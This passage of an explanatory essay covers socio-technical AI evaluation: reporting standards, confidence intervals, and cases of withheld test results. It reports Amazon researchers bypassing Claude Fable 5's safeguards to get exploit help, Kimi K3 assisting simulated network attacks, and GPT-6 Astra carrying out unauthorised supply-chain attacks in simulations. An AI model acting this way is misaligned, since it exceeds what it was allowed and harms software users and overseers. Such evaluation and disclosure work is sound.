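| People who qualify still apply | The trial, and interviews with people who didn't apply | The trial suggests the opposite |
| Staff catch the most serious errors | Practice claims with known errors | Staff knew that evaluators were watching |
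| The agency will notice if the results get worse | Monthly checks of a random sample of paid claims | The sample leaves out people who never claimed |

The second claim fails, so the agency can't draw its conclusion, however low the error rate is.

Readers of a written argument can still miss evidence that its author left out, or fail to see how doubts add up. If each of four independent claims is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 66%. The agency could ask someone with no stake in the launch, perhaps the charity, to write the best case against launching. For a decision where people could lose their income, I would put the argument first and the profile underneath, and keep the index for routine monitoring.

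### What a report has to state

Canada's guidance on reporting, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes from ISED, the government department that hosts the country's AI safety institute. It recommends openness by default and, at a minimum, reporting the evaluation's purpose and method, the system and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The guidance is mainly about testing models and the systems built on them. When an evaluation involves human participants, readers also need to know who they were and what they would have used instead of the AI system.

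| What to state | What it tells a reader of the chatbot report |
|---|---|
| Purpose and setting | Whether the results concern a launch to the public or a tool for caseworkers |
| System version | Which model, instructions and filters the evaluators tested |
| Access | Whether they saw the usage logs or only the public website |
| Participants | Whether real claimants took part, how the evaluators recruited them and how many dropped out |
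| Comparison | Whether the alternative was the phone line, an older chatbot or nothing |
| Method | What counted as a wrong answer, and who decided |
| Uncertainty | How far the result could differ with other questions or other people |
| What was not tested | Which languages, groups and long-term effects remain unknown |
| Conflicts of interest | Whether the chatbot's supplier paid for the evaluation |

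ISED calls for almost every evaluation to report confidence intervals. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar questions is 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

However, one system can be better than another even when their intervals overlap. Suppose one model gets 830 of 1,000 questions right, and another gets the same 830 right plus 20 more. Their intervals overlap, but the second model is very probably better on questions of this kind. A report that compares two systems should therefore also give an interval for the difference between them.

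### The list applied to Kimi K3

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI does well on several of these points. It identifies the model and its release date, covers only cyber capabilities, and states conditions for its main conclusion. According to the passage quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model can attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial network access.

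The comparisons are useful too. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2, another Chinese model whose weights were already public, achieved a full exploit, while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. The comparison with GLM-5.2 matters more to network defenders, because it suggests what Kimi K3 adds to the models attackers can already download.

The most important missing evidence is about people. The model worked through the simulated attack alone, so the result doesn't show how much the model would help a moderately skilled criminal, or how hard that person would find it to gain initial access. The simulation also had no active defenders, so a hospital can't use the result to estimate its own risk.

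The success rate is also very uncertain. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports one success in ten attempts, which shows that the model can complete the attack but is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%.

Finally, the institutes published their results before Moonshot released the weights. The results therefore don't cover versions that others have since modified, for example by removing safeguards. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and these gaps are understandable in such quick work. A follow-up could fill some of them.

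### Reasons for withholding results

Some details are dangerous to publish. ISED advises evaluators to withhold methods for getting around a model's safeguards and test questions that explain how to make weapons. It also recommends keeping many ordinary test questions private to limit contamination.

Developers have commercial reasons for secrecy. *New AI Executive Order*, a summary of the June 2026 order by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls the order's confidentiality and intellectual property protections critical to developers who want to stop information about their models from spreading. An institute that depends on voluntary access may also withhold findings to protect that access.

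These reasons rarely justify withholding everything. ISED distinguishes between what evaluators tell the public, trusted bodies such as other governments, and the developer. The developer may need the exact prompts that broke its safeguards, while the public needs to know that the safeguards failed and how serious the failure was. If a set of questions is too dangerous to publish, evaluators can still describe how they wrote and checked it, and perhaps publish harmless examples.

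### The unpublished red-teaming report

NIST's pilot included an online red-teaming event in September and October 2024, for which 457 people enrolled. The organisers chose participants for a second exercise from the 30 highest scorers and held it in person at CAMLIS, a cybersecurity conference. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how two teams attacked office software that used generative AI, which four companies or other owners had submitted. The red teamers also judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for such attacks.

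NIST never published the report on this exercise. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the findings stayed private to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

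The Decoder based its account on WIRED's reporting, so the two count as one source for the motive. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom organised the exercise, independently confirm that it took place, but they refer only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner" and don't discuss why the report remained unpublished. There is therefore strong evidence that the exercise happened, but the evidence of political pressure comes from unnamed people.

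Whatever the motive, the secrecy prevented organisations choosing office software from learning which weaknesses the teams had found, and other evaluators from learning whether NIST's list of risks had helped. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for the same kind of red teaming, but outsiders can't tell whether any of its drafters had read the report.

### The lawsuit over the American framework

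The White House has also kept secret its framework for testing models before release, although several companies have seen it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft were also among the companies at a meeting to review the framework on 4 August. Most public information about it comes from unnamed people. For example, sources told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the framework excludes open models.

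Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), published on the group's website. The defendants are two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that the group called the framework a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

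The government first released 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus published some of them, and nearly everything of interest was redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

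The government's letter of 30 October lists 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that it is withholding in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises them:

| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information law, and privileged government discussions |
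| A draft executive order from May, which the government cites for the framework's legal authority | 7 | Privileged government discussions |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law and commercial confidentiality |

The government claims commercial confidentiality for the messages but not for the framework, so protecting companies' secrets can't explain why it withholds the framework's seven pages of rules from the public. National security might explain it, if the rules reveal what the tests look for. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of 6 November.

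ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework, but asks it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. The 28 organisations that signed include the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They argue that a framework known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needs to see the framework before writing AI laws.

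I think it is right to distinguish test questions from the rules for making decisions. Publishing a test question can ruin the test, but institutes can usually safely publish who decides, on what kind of evidence, and how a developer can appeal. Unless those rules are public, nobody outside government can tell whether its testers considered the people who will use a model, or only its hacking ability.

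### What happens to a finding

In the best-documented case of a finding that led to action, the finding came from a company rather than an institute. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

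Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The finding had an effect, but it is harder to judge whether the response made anyone safer. Anthropic says every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the technique gave attackers little extra help. The company also says that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that researchers at the American centre tested the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. Its announcement doesn't include the centre's own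 results or say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on.

The 99% also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Suppose an attack works on 120 of 200 prompts before a fix and on 1 of the same 200 afterwards. If it still works on 60 of 200 reworded prompts, the fix mostly blocks the old wording. An outside evaluator would need to test new versions of the attack to find out whether the fix has this weakness. Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to submit new ways around the safeguards, which gives outsiders a partial check.

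The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests from ordinary users, which the announcement mentions but doesn't measure. If it stopped 99 of 100 attacks but also blocked an extra 1% of a million legitimate requests, it would disrupt ordinary work 10,000 times. A socio-technical report on the fix would include both the share of attacks stopped and the number of additional legitimate requests blocked.

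Sometimes a finding doesn't stop a release. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*, notes that the British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and that its safeguards had failed in their tests. Moonshot released the weights within days. The institutes had no power to stop it, and people who run the model on their own computers can now avoid the safeguards of Moonshot's service. The warning may have helped defenders prepare, but nobody has measured whether it did.

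The British institute's record is harder to check. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding "dozens of vulnerabilities", a figure from the annual report of its parent government department. Not all of those vulnerabilities may have been fixed. The institute does publish some unwelcome results. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The report is some evidence against the worry that the institute protects developers to keep its access, though it doesn't show what OpenAI changed.

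An institute could make its effect easier to check by keeping a public record of each serious finding, with the date it told the developer, the developer's response and the result of a retest. It could leave out dangerous details and delay publishing each entry until the developer has had time to fix the fault. Security researchers already disclose software flaws in roughly this way, and AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have studied how to adapt the practice to AI safeguards.

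Findings about people often have no technical fix, so evaluators should also report who can act on them. If the benefits chatbot discourages people who qualify, the supplier can correct its answers, but only the agency can invite those people to apply again.

Some findings are meant for policymakers. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) sets out numbered "evidence judgements" and says that the evidence doesn't yet answer many of the questions that matter most for policy. Five days later, AISI's *AI and the future of work* described a pilot study that used a representative sample of British workers to measure how much AI raises productivity on common workplace tasks. AISI ran the study alongside the government's new unit on AI and work, so the findings had an audience from the start. That makes it easier for research to affect policy,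 but isn't evidence that any policy has changed.

### How to recognise a socio-technical evaluation

An evaluator can add a satisfaction survey to a benchmark and call the result socio-technical. These questions help a reader tell the difference:

1. Does the report name the people, the setting and the harm or benefit it is about, or only a model and a score?
2. Did people use the system for its intended purpose, and did the evaluators record what they did as well as what they thought of it?
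3. Did the evaluators compare the results with what those people would otherwise have used?
4. Did the evaluators examine the deployer's part, such as staff checks, instructions and time pressure?
5. Are there separate results for the people with the most to lose?
6. Could the evidence about people have changed the conclusion? If the conclusion would be the same whatever the participants had done, the evaluation is a technical one with a survey attached.
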